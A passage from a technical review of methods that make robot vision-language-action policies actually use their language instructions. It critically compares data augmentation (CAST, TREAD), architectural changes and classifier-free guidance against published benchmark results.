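Glossop and colleagues justify the method with a lower bound on the information that the instruction adds. Let c be the simple command that describes an action. If the instruction affects c only through the action, then

I(a;g|s) ≥ H(c|s) − H(c|g,s).

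The first term grows when the same image is paired with more varied commands, and the second is small when the instruction makes the command clear. If left, right and straight are equally common and the instruction always identifies which one applies, the bound is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

A policy can satisfy the bound without understanding the whole instruction. If the instruction is "turn right at the orange table", the word "right" could supply all the information the bound counts, so the policy would not need to look for the table. A test of grounding therefore needs instructions that name a destination without giving a direction.

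For navigation, Glossop and colleagues generated 86,000 alternative movements from existing recordings. They fine-tuned PaliGemma on the augmented data and compared it with an otherwise identical policy trained only on descriptions of what the robots had done. They tested both policies on 27 instructions in three real environments, with five trials each. The policy trained with alternatives did 27% better, presumably in percentage points, since they also describe the success rate as roughly doubled.

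The policy without alternatives moved competently but largely ignored language. It did best on instructions it could nearly satisfy by avoiding collisions, such as "move between the rows of chairs", and worse when it had to reach a particular object.

A second experiment used the 60,000 demonstrations in the Bridge collection, from which the researchers generated 500,000 alternative instructions paired with actions. They tested six tasks on a real arm, with ten trials per task for each policy. Without distractors, policies trained with and without the alternatives performed similarly. With distractors, training on the alternatives doubled the success rate. The policy trained without them often wavered between plausible actions, such as putting an object in the pot or on the cloth.

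Neither experiment held the amount of training data fixed, but extra data that only improved the policy's movements should have helped without distractors too. The improvement appeared only where the robot had to choose, which suggests that the alternatives improved its use of the instruction. The comparison still can't separate the effect of their variety from that of their source. Their actions came from a policy that had learned from detailed sub-task labels, so the new policy may have inherited knowledge that the ordinary one lacked.

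No camera recorded what the robot would have seen after an alternative action such as turning left, so training covers only the start of the turn. Glossop and colleagues suggest this is one reason their policy often failed to resume its task after avoiding a person. When someone walked in front of the robot in the hallway, its success rate fell from 63% to 37% in the morning and to 43% at night.

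### TREAD: splitting and rewording demonstrations

TREAD, the method of Kuramshin and colleagues, changes the instructions but not the recorded movements. A VLM first lists the steps of a task, then finds each one in the video. One demonstration of putting a mug on a plate and a pudding beside it becomes eight short ones, including "grasp the white mug" and "lift the white mug". The VLM then rewrites the instructions using the colours, shapes and positions of the objects.

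This mostly adds wordings and shorter goals, because every image keeps its original action. For example, the frame in which the arm reaches for the mug is now paired with both "grasp the white mug" and the full instruction, but the correct action is the same for both. A shorter goal could still help a policy reuse a familiar step in another scene.

Kuramshin and colleagues fine-tuned π0-FAST and Octo, a smaller robot policy without a pretrained VLM. They used five demonstrations per task from a subset of LIBERO-100, a larger suite than the four described earlier. One test reworded familiar tasks, and another paired familiar instructions with scenes where the policy had not seen them. The table gives success and standard errors for tasks with a single goal.

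| Test and policy | Original data | Split | Split and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording, π0-FAST | 47 ± 20% | 77 ± 7% | 67 ± 14% |
| New wording, Octo | 82 ± 2% | 76 ± 17% | 91 ± 6% |
| New scene, π0-FAST | 28 ± 18% | 31 ± 20% | 34 ± 16% |
| New scene, Octo | 7 ± 4% | 27 ± 10% | about 22% |

According to the paper's text, TREAD improved Octo by 20% and π0-FAST by 9% on new wordings, but in the paper's results π0-FAST gained 20 points and Octo gained 9. Given the standard errors, both gains could be due to chance.

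The results also do not show that varied wording caused the improvement. For π0-FAST, splitting alone did better than splitting and rewording together. For Octo, only the combination beat the original data.

Kuramshin and colleagues also chose their settings in a way that favours TREAD. They tried several ratios of original to new data and reported the best one for each augmented mixture, whereas the original data had no ratio to tune. Across the ratios they compared, Octo with TREAD scored 89%, 69% and 73% on reworded single-goal tasks. The last two scores are below the 82% that Octo scored with the original data.

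On tasks with two goals, TREAD mainly helped the policies complete one of them. In new scenes, the rate of completing the first goal rose by about 30 percentage points for Octo and 9 for π0-FAST. But neither policy completed both goals in these scenes after TREAD, whereas π0-FAST had completed both 7% of the time before. On reworded tasks, the rate of completing both goals hardly changed, rising from 36% to 39% for π0-FAST and from 30% to 31% for Octo.

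### Does more varied wording make policies robust?

Robot datasets have little variety in their instructions' wording. Hou and Zhao cite an audit which found that fewer than 2% of instructions in VLA training datasets were linguistically unique. Jang and colleagues used one command per task in BC-Z, usually a verb followed by a noun, and recommended collecting varied descriptions from people.

There is still little evidence that such descriptions would help. Moskalenko and colleagues tested several VLAs on simulated tasks that crowdworkers had rephrased. LLARP, a policy for household robots, had trained on more varied commands, which they suggest made it fairly robust, but its success rate fell 14.6 points, from 98.3% to 83.7%. π0 lost less, between 7.8 and 13.0 points on the four LIBERO suites, even though the commands there are plainer. The two policies did different tasks in different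 simulators, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of wording.

LLARP's success rate was 97.4% on paraphrases written by a language model and 83.7% on those written by crowdworkers. Moskalenko and colleagues noticed that people varied more in how they described places and actions. But on most LIBERO suites, π0 and OpenVLA performed about the same on both kinds of paraphrase. A developer who trains on generated wordings should therefore test on sentences written by people, at least for tasks like LLARP's.

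### LangGap: correct labels and little transfer

CAST and TREAD save effort by reusing recordings. Hou and Zhao instead generated scripted demonstrations for LangGap. These have accurate instructions and camera footage of what happens after the robot chooses the new task. They cover 16 of the 59 new tasks, leaving the other 43 in the same scenes for testing.

As described earlier, π0.5 learned a single new task easily but struggled with larger sets. The full benchmark also provides evidence on transfer. The table compares the starting policy with two policies trained on the 40 original LIBERO tasks and some new ones.

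| Policy | Original tasks | All 59 new tasks | New tasks in LIBERO-Spatial scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 before this training | 93.8% | 21.4% | 5.9% |
| With 5 new tasks | 89.5% | 22.8% | 10.2% |
| With 16 new tasks | 85.5% | 20.4% | 7.1% |

The 59 tasks include those used in training. On the 43 tasks it hadn't trained on, the policy trained on 16 tasks succeeded about 18% of the time, compared with about 20% before the extra tasks were added. The extra tasks evidently didn't teach it to follow new requests in those scenes. Success on requests for a new destination did rise, but only from zero to 5%.

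This result counts against the idea that a few extra tasks per scene are enough, but it is a weak test of adding tasks on a larger scale. The 16 tasks came from three suites, and only four belonged to the ten LIBERO-Object scenes, so at least six of those scenes kept a single task. The policy may also have trained too little on each new demonstration, as discussed earlier. CAST had tens of thousands of alternatives spread over many scenes, and its larger scale could explain much of the difference in outcome.

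### Errors in generated labels

Generated instructions are often wrong. Glossop and colleagues had 11 people judge 440 of CAST's navigation labels. About 60% of the descriptions of actual movements and about 70% of the alternatives were fully correct. Filtering had already cut the descriptions of actual movements from 320,000 to 65,000.

Some errors do far more damage than others. Suppose a robot turns left or right equally often at a junction. Correct labels add 1 bit of information about the turn. If 30% of the labels named the opposite direction, the information would fall to 0.12 bits, because

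1 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.7 log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.12.

At 40% it would be only 0.03 bits, and a policy could ignore the instruction at almost no cost.

CAST largely avoids this error. The VLM writes the instruction and the simple command together, and the command determines the action. The judges found that the VLM usually described the objects and the robot's motion correctly, and that most mistakes were about how the motion related to the scene. For example, one label described the robot as moving along a path towards a building when it had left the path. Such a label still carries information about the direction, but the policy learns the wrong meaning of "along the path" from it.

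Some of the generated alternative movements would also probably have ended in a collision. The trained policy still avoided obstacles well, perhaps because the real recordings contained many examples of safe driving.

Splitting a demonstration into steps can introduce other errors. If the VLM marks the end of a step too late, the label "grasp the mug" also covers frames in which the arm is already lifting it. Kuramshin and colleagues got poor results when they asked for the whole segmentation at once, which is why they first ask for a list of steps. In one of the worked examples they show the VLM, the task names the left plate but the steps name the right one. Such a mistake matters most in a scene with two plates, where the policy needs the instruction to choose between them.

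Rewording an instruction can also remove the detail that identifies the target. In TREAD's example, the chocolate pudding becomes "the small rectangular object". This is clear if only one object on the table fits the description, but ambiguous if two boxes are in view. A useful check is to show a person the first image and the new instruction and ask which object the robot should take.

### Is multi-task pretraining enough?

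Broad pretraining produces policies that make considerable use of their goals. BC-Z's policy reached for the right objects in new combinations, and the released π0.5 usually reached for the requested object before any fine-tuning.

But the number of tasks alone does not predict whether a policy uses its goal. VPT learned from a very wide range of behaviour and tended to ignore text. The ordinary policy in the CAST experiment trained on all of Bridge and still did poorly when there were distractors. A policy that learned to use its goal during pretraining can also come to use it less during narrow fine-tuning.

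None of these pretraining studies holds the amount of data fixed while changing the number of tasks per scene. BC-Z compared 25,877 demonstrations with 1,000, CAST added generated data to one side of its comparison, and LangGap's configurations differed in both the number of tasks and the number of demonstrations. The cube experiment by Garg and colleagues comes closest. It kept the number of demonstrations at 30 and varied only whether both cubes were in view, but it tested fine-tuning on a very small scale.

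Researchers could easily run a larger version by recording four tasks in kitchens where all four are always possible, with 30 demonstrations per task in each kitchen used for it. The four tasks would share the same three kitchens in one dataset, while each would have three kitchens of its own in the other. Both datasets would contain 360 demonstrations, 90 per task, but the first image would leave 2 bits of uncertainty about the task in the shared kitchens and none in the separate ones. Each policy would then be asked to do each task in a new kitchen. Training in separate kitchens should help with this, because the policy would have learned from 12 rooms instead of three. If the policy trained in shared kitchens still followed goals better, that would be strong evidence for the value of several tasks per scene.

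## Changes to architecture, training objective and inference

Many existing robot demonstrations come from scenes that had only one task each, and Lian and colleagues point out that recording them again would be expensive. Researchers have therefore also changed the network's structure, the loss, or the way the policy computes an action at run time. An early example comes from self-driving cars.

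### A separate output for each command

*End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller et al., 2017) trained a policy to drive a simulated car, using two hours of human driving in one town. Near a junction, the driver pressed a button to give the command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Otherwise, the command was to follow the road. The policy predicted steering and acceleration from a camera image and the car's speed. The table gives the share of 50 trips that reached the destination in time.

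| What tells the policy where to go | Training town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 26% |
| A vector pointing to the destination | 24% | 30% |
| A command, as an ordinary input | 78% | 52% |
| A command that selects an output branch | 88% | 64% |

With an ordinary command input, small separate networks process the image, the speed and the command, and shared layers then turn the combined result into an action. In the branched version, each command has its own output layers:

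F(o, cᵢ) = Aᵢ(J(o)),

where J computes shared features of the observation o and Aᵢ is the branch for command cᵢ. The command does nothing except select the branch.

Suppose half the demonstrations at a junction turn left (steering −1) and half turn right (+1). A policy with an ordinary command input could ignore the command and steer 0, which sends the car between the two roads. Branching prevents this because the left branch trains only on left turns, so the right turns can't pull its output towards the average. Training also can't shrink the command's influence, because the command doesn't pass through any weights.

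Branching makes commands use different weights, but it does not guarantee that they produce different or suitable actions. If two commands always led to the same action, their branches could learn the same function. If the demonstrations at some junction were all left turns, the right-turn branch would have no training data from that junction, and its behaviour there would depend on what it had learned at other junctions. This usually works in driving because right turns look much alike.

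The method only suits a small, fixed set of commands, because each command needs its own layers and enough demonstrations to train them. LIBERO's 130 tasks would need 130 branches, and the branches for "put the mug on the tray" and "put the mug on the plate" would share only the features in J. A sentence that wasn't in the training data would have no branch. A developer could send it to the branch of the most similar training sentence, but the result would be the lookup policy described earlier.

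Codevilla and colleagues designed the branches because nothing forces a network to use an ordinary command input. In their tests, however, the policy with such an input mostly did use it, completing 78% of trips compared with 20% for the unconditioned policy. The branched policy completed 88%, a gain of five trips out of 50 that could be chance, although the new town shows a similar gap. On a physical one-fifth-scale truck, the policy with command input missed 11.1% of turns over three runs, or about five turns, while the branched policy missed none.

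Both versions were also trained on batches with the same number of examples for each command, so the long stretches of ordinary road, where the command matters little, did not dominate the gradient.

The vector to the destination was accurate at every step, but it added only two successful trips in each town compared with the unconditioned policy. The policy did use the vector. The car eventually left the road while trying to drive straight to its destination, and in the training town it drove 1.87 km between infractions, compared with 5.76 km for the unconditioned policy. The vector helped so little because the correct turn depends on the street layout. If the destination is ahead and to the left, the driver may need the next left turn or the one after it, and neither the vector nor the image shows which. A command does specify the turn, because a route planner has already chosen it using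 a map.

### Commands without branches

*Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation* (Wang, Ścibior and Wood, 2019) reports that the code for the branched policy includes hand-written rules that smooth the turns and keep the car from stopping. In the paper's own tests in the training town, the branched policy completed 84% of trips with these rules and 73% without them. A policy with an ordinary command input completed 56%. The branches helped, but part of the branched policy's advantage came from the rules.

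Their alternative keeps a single output network and adds a random variable z, which stands for the driver's state of mind. The model generates z from the observation x, then the command c, then the action a from all three. At run time, the user sets c and the model samples z. Training maximises

E[log p(a | c, z, x)] + E[log p(c | z, x)] − KL(q(z | a, c, x) ‖ p(z | x)),

where q is a helper network that sees the action and the command during training only.

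The policy may disregard c if z stores the direction of the turn. At a junction where left and right are equally common, storing the direction in z adds 1 bit to the KL term but removes 1 bit from the loss for predicting c. The total is the same, so the objective alone doesn't make the policy take the direction from c. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the direction out of z can be hard, but found that ordinary training did this well enough. Their model completed 88% of trips in the training town and 71% in the new one, compared with 84% and 61% for the branched policy with its extra rules.

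Wang and colleagues use command augmentation to address the opposite problem, a car that follows commands when it shouldn't. All the policies above drove off the road if told to turn where there was no turning. The augmentation splits the command into one that the user issues and one that the car executes, and adds training examples in which the two differ. On ordinary road, every issued command maps to "stay in lane". At a junction, an issued "stay in lane" maps to whatever turn the driver made.

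One driving policy was trained with extra examples that pair four different commands with the same action on ordinary road, to make the command uninformative there. When 10% of the commands were replaced at random, this policy still completed 83% of trips in the training town, while the other policies completed between 13% and 19%. A robot arm could be trained similarly for requests it can't carry out, such as fetching a bottle that isn't there.

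### LangForce: rewarding actions that reveal the instruction

Language needs a method that doesn't depend on a list of commands. Lian and colleagues start from the log-likelihood ratio between a conditioned and an unconditioned policy, which Bayes' rule lets them write in two ways:

log [π(a|s,g) / p(a|s)] = log p(g|s,a) − log p(g|s).

If the conditioned policy gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.9 and the unconditioned one gives it 0.5, the log ratio is log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85 bits. If both give it 0.9, the log ratio is zero. The right-hand side expresses the same quantity in terms of how much more probable the instruction becomes after seeing the action. Averaged over the demonstrations, the log ratio between the best conditioned and unconditioned policies is the conditional mutual information from the information bound, so no objective can raise it above zero in scenes that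 always had the same task.

LangForce gives the VLM 64 extra tokens, called latent action queries. Only the vectors of these tokens go to the action head, which produces movements. Each training example passes through the VLM twice. The first pass orders the input as image, queries, instruction. Because a token can attend only to earlier tokens, the queries have access to the image but not the instruction. The second pass puts the instruction before the queries, so they have access to both.

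The action head learns to predict the demonstrated action from either set of queries, with a weight of 0.3 on the image-only pass and 0.7 on the full one. The gradient of the image-only action loss stops at the queries, which keeps that loss from training the VLM to use the visual shortcut. At run time the policy uses only the full pass, so it is no slower than before.

A third term, with a weight of 0.1, implements the ratio:

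log p(g | s, queries) − sg[log p(g | s)].

Here the VLM estimates the probability of the instruction's words with and without the queries. The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which means the optimiser treats what follows as a constant. Without it, the network could raise the ratio by becoming worse at predicting the instruction from the image, which would damage its language ability.

This implementation doesn't match the derivation. The queries in the ratio come from the image-only pass, so they can't contain any information about the demonstrated action that the image lacks, and for an ideal predictor the ratio would always be zero. Since the second part is a constant, the gradient comes entirely from the first part, which trains the network to predict the instruction from the image. Lian and colleagues warn that learning this prediction can strengthen the visual shortcut. The term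 may still help, for example by making the queries represent the scene in a form closer to language, but it doesn't directly penalise a policy for ignoring its instruction.

On SimplerEnv, success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. Lian and colleagues also tested versions without some of the parts.

| Version | Success on SimplerEnv |
|---|---|
| Original model | 55.2% |
| With latent action queries | 57.5% |
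| With queries and the image-only pass | 61.3% |
| Full LangForce | 66.5% |

More than half of the gain came before they added the ratio term. The term's contribution is uncertain because they compared several weights on this same benchmark and reported the best. With a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.1, success was 61.6%, about the same as without the term.

The LangForce paper also presents a measurement from LIBERO-Goal as evidence that LangForce preserves uncertainty about the task, but the measurement shows only that LangForce was worse than the original model at predicting the instructions. Given the image, the original model's loss on the correct instruction was 8.51 nats per token, and LangForce's was 9.47. A predictor that knew the ten instructions and guessed evenly among them would have a loss of only ln 10, or 2.3 nats, for the whole sentence, so both models predicted the instructions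 very poorly.

The best evidence for goal use in LangForce's own tests comes from an experiment with a real robot arm and four vegetables. The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations with each vegetable in the same scene. LangForce then succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the original model. That gap is too large to be chance, but the researchers counted only successes, so some of the improvement may come from better grasping rather than more use of the goal.

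### Learning to move before learning to listen

Xu and colleagues propose two methods that train the policy on images alone first and add language afterwards. In BayesVLA, Xu and colleagues factorise the policy as

π(a|s,g) ∝ p(a|s) · L(g|s,a).

The prior p(a|s) covers what the robot could sensibly do in the scene, and the likelihood L measures how well each action matches the instruction. Suppose the user asks for the mug, the prior is 0.5 each for grasping the mug and grasping the bowl, and the likelihood is 0.9 for the mug and 0.1 for the bowl. The policy then chooses the mug with 90% probability.

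The factorisation helps only if the prior gives both options enough probability. In a scene where the demonstrators always took the bowl, a prior learned from their data might be 0.01 for the mug and 0.99 for the bowl. With the same likelihood, the mug's probability would then be only about 8%.

BayesVLA avoids this for grasping by taking its prior from AnyGrasp, an existing model that proposes grasps on the objects present. A second network, built on the image-and-text model CLIP, learns to choose among the proposals according to the instruction. For the movement after the grasp, Xu and colleagues train a trajectory generator on images, freeze most of it, and then train extra attention layers that take the instruction as input.

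The BayesVLA paper reports that, on the group's own randomised pick-and-place benchmark, BayesVLA succeeded in 84% of trials with familiar objects and π0.5 in 48%. In the same group's later paper on APT, π0.5 scored 84% on what the paper describes as the same benchmark, and it beat BayesVLA's published scores with new objects and new containers. Much of BayesVLA's original advantage may therefore have come from a weak π0.5 baseline.

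Xu and colleagues simplified the idea in APT (action expert pretraining). In the first stage, they freeze the VLM and train the action expert, at half its final depth, on images with all language tokens masked. In the second stage, they insert a new layer after each existing one, remove the mask and train the whole action expert, optionally together with the VLM. A learned gate on each layer controls how strongly the VLM's features enter. Unlike BayesVLA, APT keeps adjusting the prior during the second stage.

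The table compares the same model with and without the image-only stage. In both versions the VLM trained along with the action expert.

| Training | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| Image-only stage first | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |
| π0.5, for comparison | 84% | 70% | 86% | 50% |

This is good evidence that the extra stage helps, because the architecture stayed the same. The gain with familiar objects is small because the ordinary version already used its instruction. The larger gains with new objects could come from better recognition, better grasping or both. On a real arm, APT succeeded in 61 of 80 trials with new objects, and π0.5 succeeded in 36. Xu and colleagues saw π0.5 sometimes grasp the wrong object and sometimes fail to pick up the right one.

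They also tested APT, LangForce and π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, which either swaps the objects and keeps the request the same, or changes the requested object and keeps the scene the same. The results are averages over the four suites.

| Policy | Objects swapped | Request changed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT | 20% | 18% |
| APT, with the VLM also trained | 27% | 28% |

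The 1% for π0.5 is probably due to the fault in LIBERO-PRO's released code, which gave policies the original instruction. When Chen and colleagues corrected the code, π0.5 averaged 26% over the same suites. APT could hardly have reached 28% with the wrong instructions, so the two policies were probably not tested in the same way. APT's advantage on changed requests almost disappears against the corrected figure. BayesVLA's advantage disappears too, because it scored 10% on changed requests in LIBERO-Object, where the figure for π0.5 was reported as 1% but is 11% when corrected.

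LangForce did far better when the request changed than when the objects moved. Xu and colleagues suggest that it relies too heavily on language, and an instruction shortcut would produce this pattern. Changing the request is therefore not a sufficient test, and strengthening the link between sentence and action doesn't by itself teach a policy to find the object.

### Training without images

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) do the reverse of APT in *LA4VLA*, removing the image during pretraining. They first checked how a standard VLA responds when the image conflicts with the instruction. They trained a small policy on short movements, such as raising or lowering the gripper, then changed the image but not the instruction.

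| Image given with the instruction | Moved in the requested direction |
|---|---|
| The matching one | 98% |
| None | 63% |
| An unrelated one from the same scene | 66% |
| One from the opposite movement | 35% |

Each figure covers 100 cases, and guessing would give 50%. When the image came from the opposite movement, the policy went the wrong way about two-thirds of the time, so the image had more influence than the words "upward" or "downward".

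To teach the policy the words directly, Lin and colleagues cut existing demonstrations into 33,000 short segments and gave each a simple description, such as moving, lifting or rotating. The policy learns to predict the movement from the description and the robot's joint readings, without an image, so the description becomes its main source of information about what to do next.

A policy can learn what "lift" means this way, but not which object is the mug. Lin and colleagues agree that choosing a target still requires vision. The method seems best suited to policies that choose the right object but the wrong action, like the one that picked objects up when asked to push them. It also can't change the incentives in later training if each fine-tuning scene has only one task.

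Mixing these segments with ordinary demonstrations in pretraining raised success on real-robot tasks by 45 percentage points, to 83.3%, and on LIBERO by 3.4 points, to 96.3%, compared with no pretraining. In a fairer comparison, Lin and colleagues report that pretraining on the segments alone did better than matched pretraining on ordinary demonstrations. But a policy can do well on most of LIBERO without language, so these success rates are weak evidence about whether the policy uses its goal.

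Gerigk and colleagues' task scrubbing keeps the image but discourages the policy from inferring the task from it. Such a method has to be selective, because the same image contains both the cue that reveals the task and the position of the object the robot must grasp. Their attention penalty isn't selective, which may be why it didn't fix the camera-angle shortcut in π0 and π0.5. Even a selective method needs suitable data. If the mug always stood on the left in its own scene, its position also identifies the task, and training can't remove the task information without removing the position.

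### Counterfactual Action Guidance

Fang and colleagues' method, Counterfactual Action Guidance, leaves the trained policy as it is and changes how it computes its actions. It adapts classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation that STEVE-1 also uses. The policy makes one prediction with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond).

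The formula follows from a preference for actions that are plausible in the scene and also point strongly to the instruction. For a strength ω, define

p_ω(a) ∝ p(a|s) · p(g|s,a)^ω.

The second factor would normally require a classifier that guesses the instruction from the action. Bayes' rule removes the need for one, because p(g|s,a) is proportional to p(a|s,g)/p(a|s). Substituting this gives

p_ω(a) ∝ p(a|s)^(1−ω) · p(a|s,g)^ω.

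If both distributions are bell curves of the same width, centred on a_uncond and a_cond, then p_ω is also a bell curve of that width, centred on the action given by the first formula. Real policies have more complicated distributions, so the first formula is an approximation for them.

Suppose the mug is 10 cm to the left of the gripper (−10) and the bowl is 10 cm to the right (+10). The robot always took the bowl in this scene, so without an instruction it aims for +10. When asked for the mug, it aims for +2.

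- With ω = 1, the result is 10 + 1 × (2 − 10) = 2. This is the ordinary policy, which still goes towards the bowl.
- With ω = 2, the result is 10 + 2 × (2 − 10) = −6, so the arm now goes towards the mug.

At −6 the gripper might touch the mug without being able to grasp it. With ω = 2.5 it would reach −10, but ω = 4 would send it to −22, well past the mug. The best ω depends on how strongly the policy already responds, which varies between requests.

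If the policy outputs +10 with and without the instruction, the difference is zero and the output stays at +10 for every ω. Guidance can only amplify an existing response to the instruction, even if that response is wrong. If the request for the mug moves the arm towards where the mug used to stand, a larger ω moves it further in that direction.

The prediction without an instruction can come from the same policy given a blank instruction, which requires no training, or from a separate unconditioned model. On LIBERO-CF, the benchmark of counterfactual instructions in familiar scenes, using a blank instruction raised π0.5's grounding rate from 30.8% to 40.5%, and using a separate model raised it to 46.3%. The separate model probably does better because it has learned what people do in each scene, whereas a blank instruction is unfamiliar to π0.5 and may disturb its movements in other ways.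 Guidance would amplify any such disturbance along with the effect of the instruction.

With the separate model, π0.5 completed the requested task in 21.7% of trials, up from 13.2%. In more than half of the trials, the robot still didn't touch the requested object. When it did, it completed the task less than half the time; guidance doesn't train the policy to grasp unfamiliar objects.

Xu and colleagues compared BayesVLA with a version that used classifier-free guidance for the movement after the grasp. With familiar objects, both succeeded in 84% of trials. With new containers, BayesVLA succeeded in 60% and the guided version in 48%. Both versions chose the grasp in the same way, so the comparison only tests how well they place the object. Xu and colleagues also tried guidance with an actual classifier, which failed in every pick-and-place trial because the classifier gave wrong signals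 when scenes differed even slightly from its training data.

### What each remedy needs and how researchers tested it

| Remedy | Data | Training | Extra work at run time | Changed requests in a fixed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command branches | A command label for each step | From scratch | None | Not tested separately; commands vary at junctions |
| LangForce | Existing demonstrations | Fine-tuning with two passes | None | Yes, by Xu and colleagues; success only |
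| BayesVLA | Existing demonstrations and a pretrained grasp model | Two stages | Grasp proposals | Yes; success only |
| APT | Existing demonstrations | Two stages of pretraining, then fine-tuning | None | Yes; success only |
| LA4VLA | Existing demonstrations, cut up and described | Extra pretraining | None | Main results are ordinary success rates |
| Guidance with a blank instruction | None | None | A second prediction | Yes; grounding and success |
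| Guidance with a separate model | Existing demonstrations | One unconditioned model | A second model | Yes; grounding and success |

The gains reported for these methods aren't comparable. LangForce's gain of 11.3 points comes from SimplerEnv, where the scene and the instruction agree, so a policy can improve simply by becoming more skilful. Guidance improved grounding by 15.5 points on LIBERO-CF, where the scene and the instruction conflict. Only the guidance results measure reaching for the right object separately from completing the task.

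The choice also depends on how much training a developer can do. APT changes how the action expert starts out, so a developer has to adopt it before large-scale pretraining to get its full benefit. Xu and colleagues found that using the two stages on task data alone still helped, but much less with new objects. Someone who has a released model but can't train it can only use guidance from a blank instruction. This is more promising for π0.5 than for π0, because π0.5 falls back on the scene's usual task when the instruction is blank, while a blank instruction seems to disrupt π0's movements.
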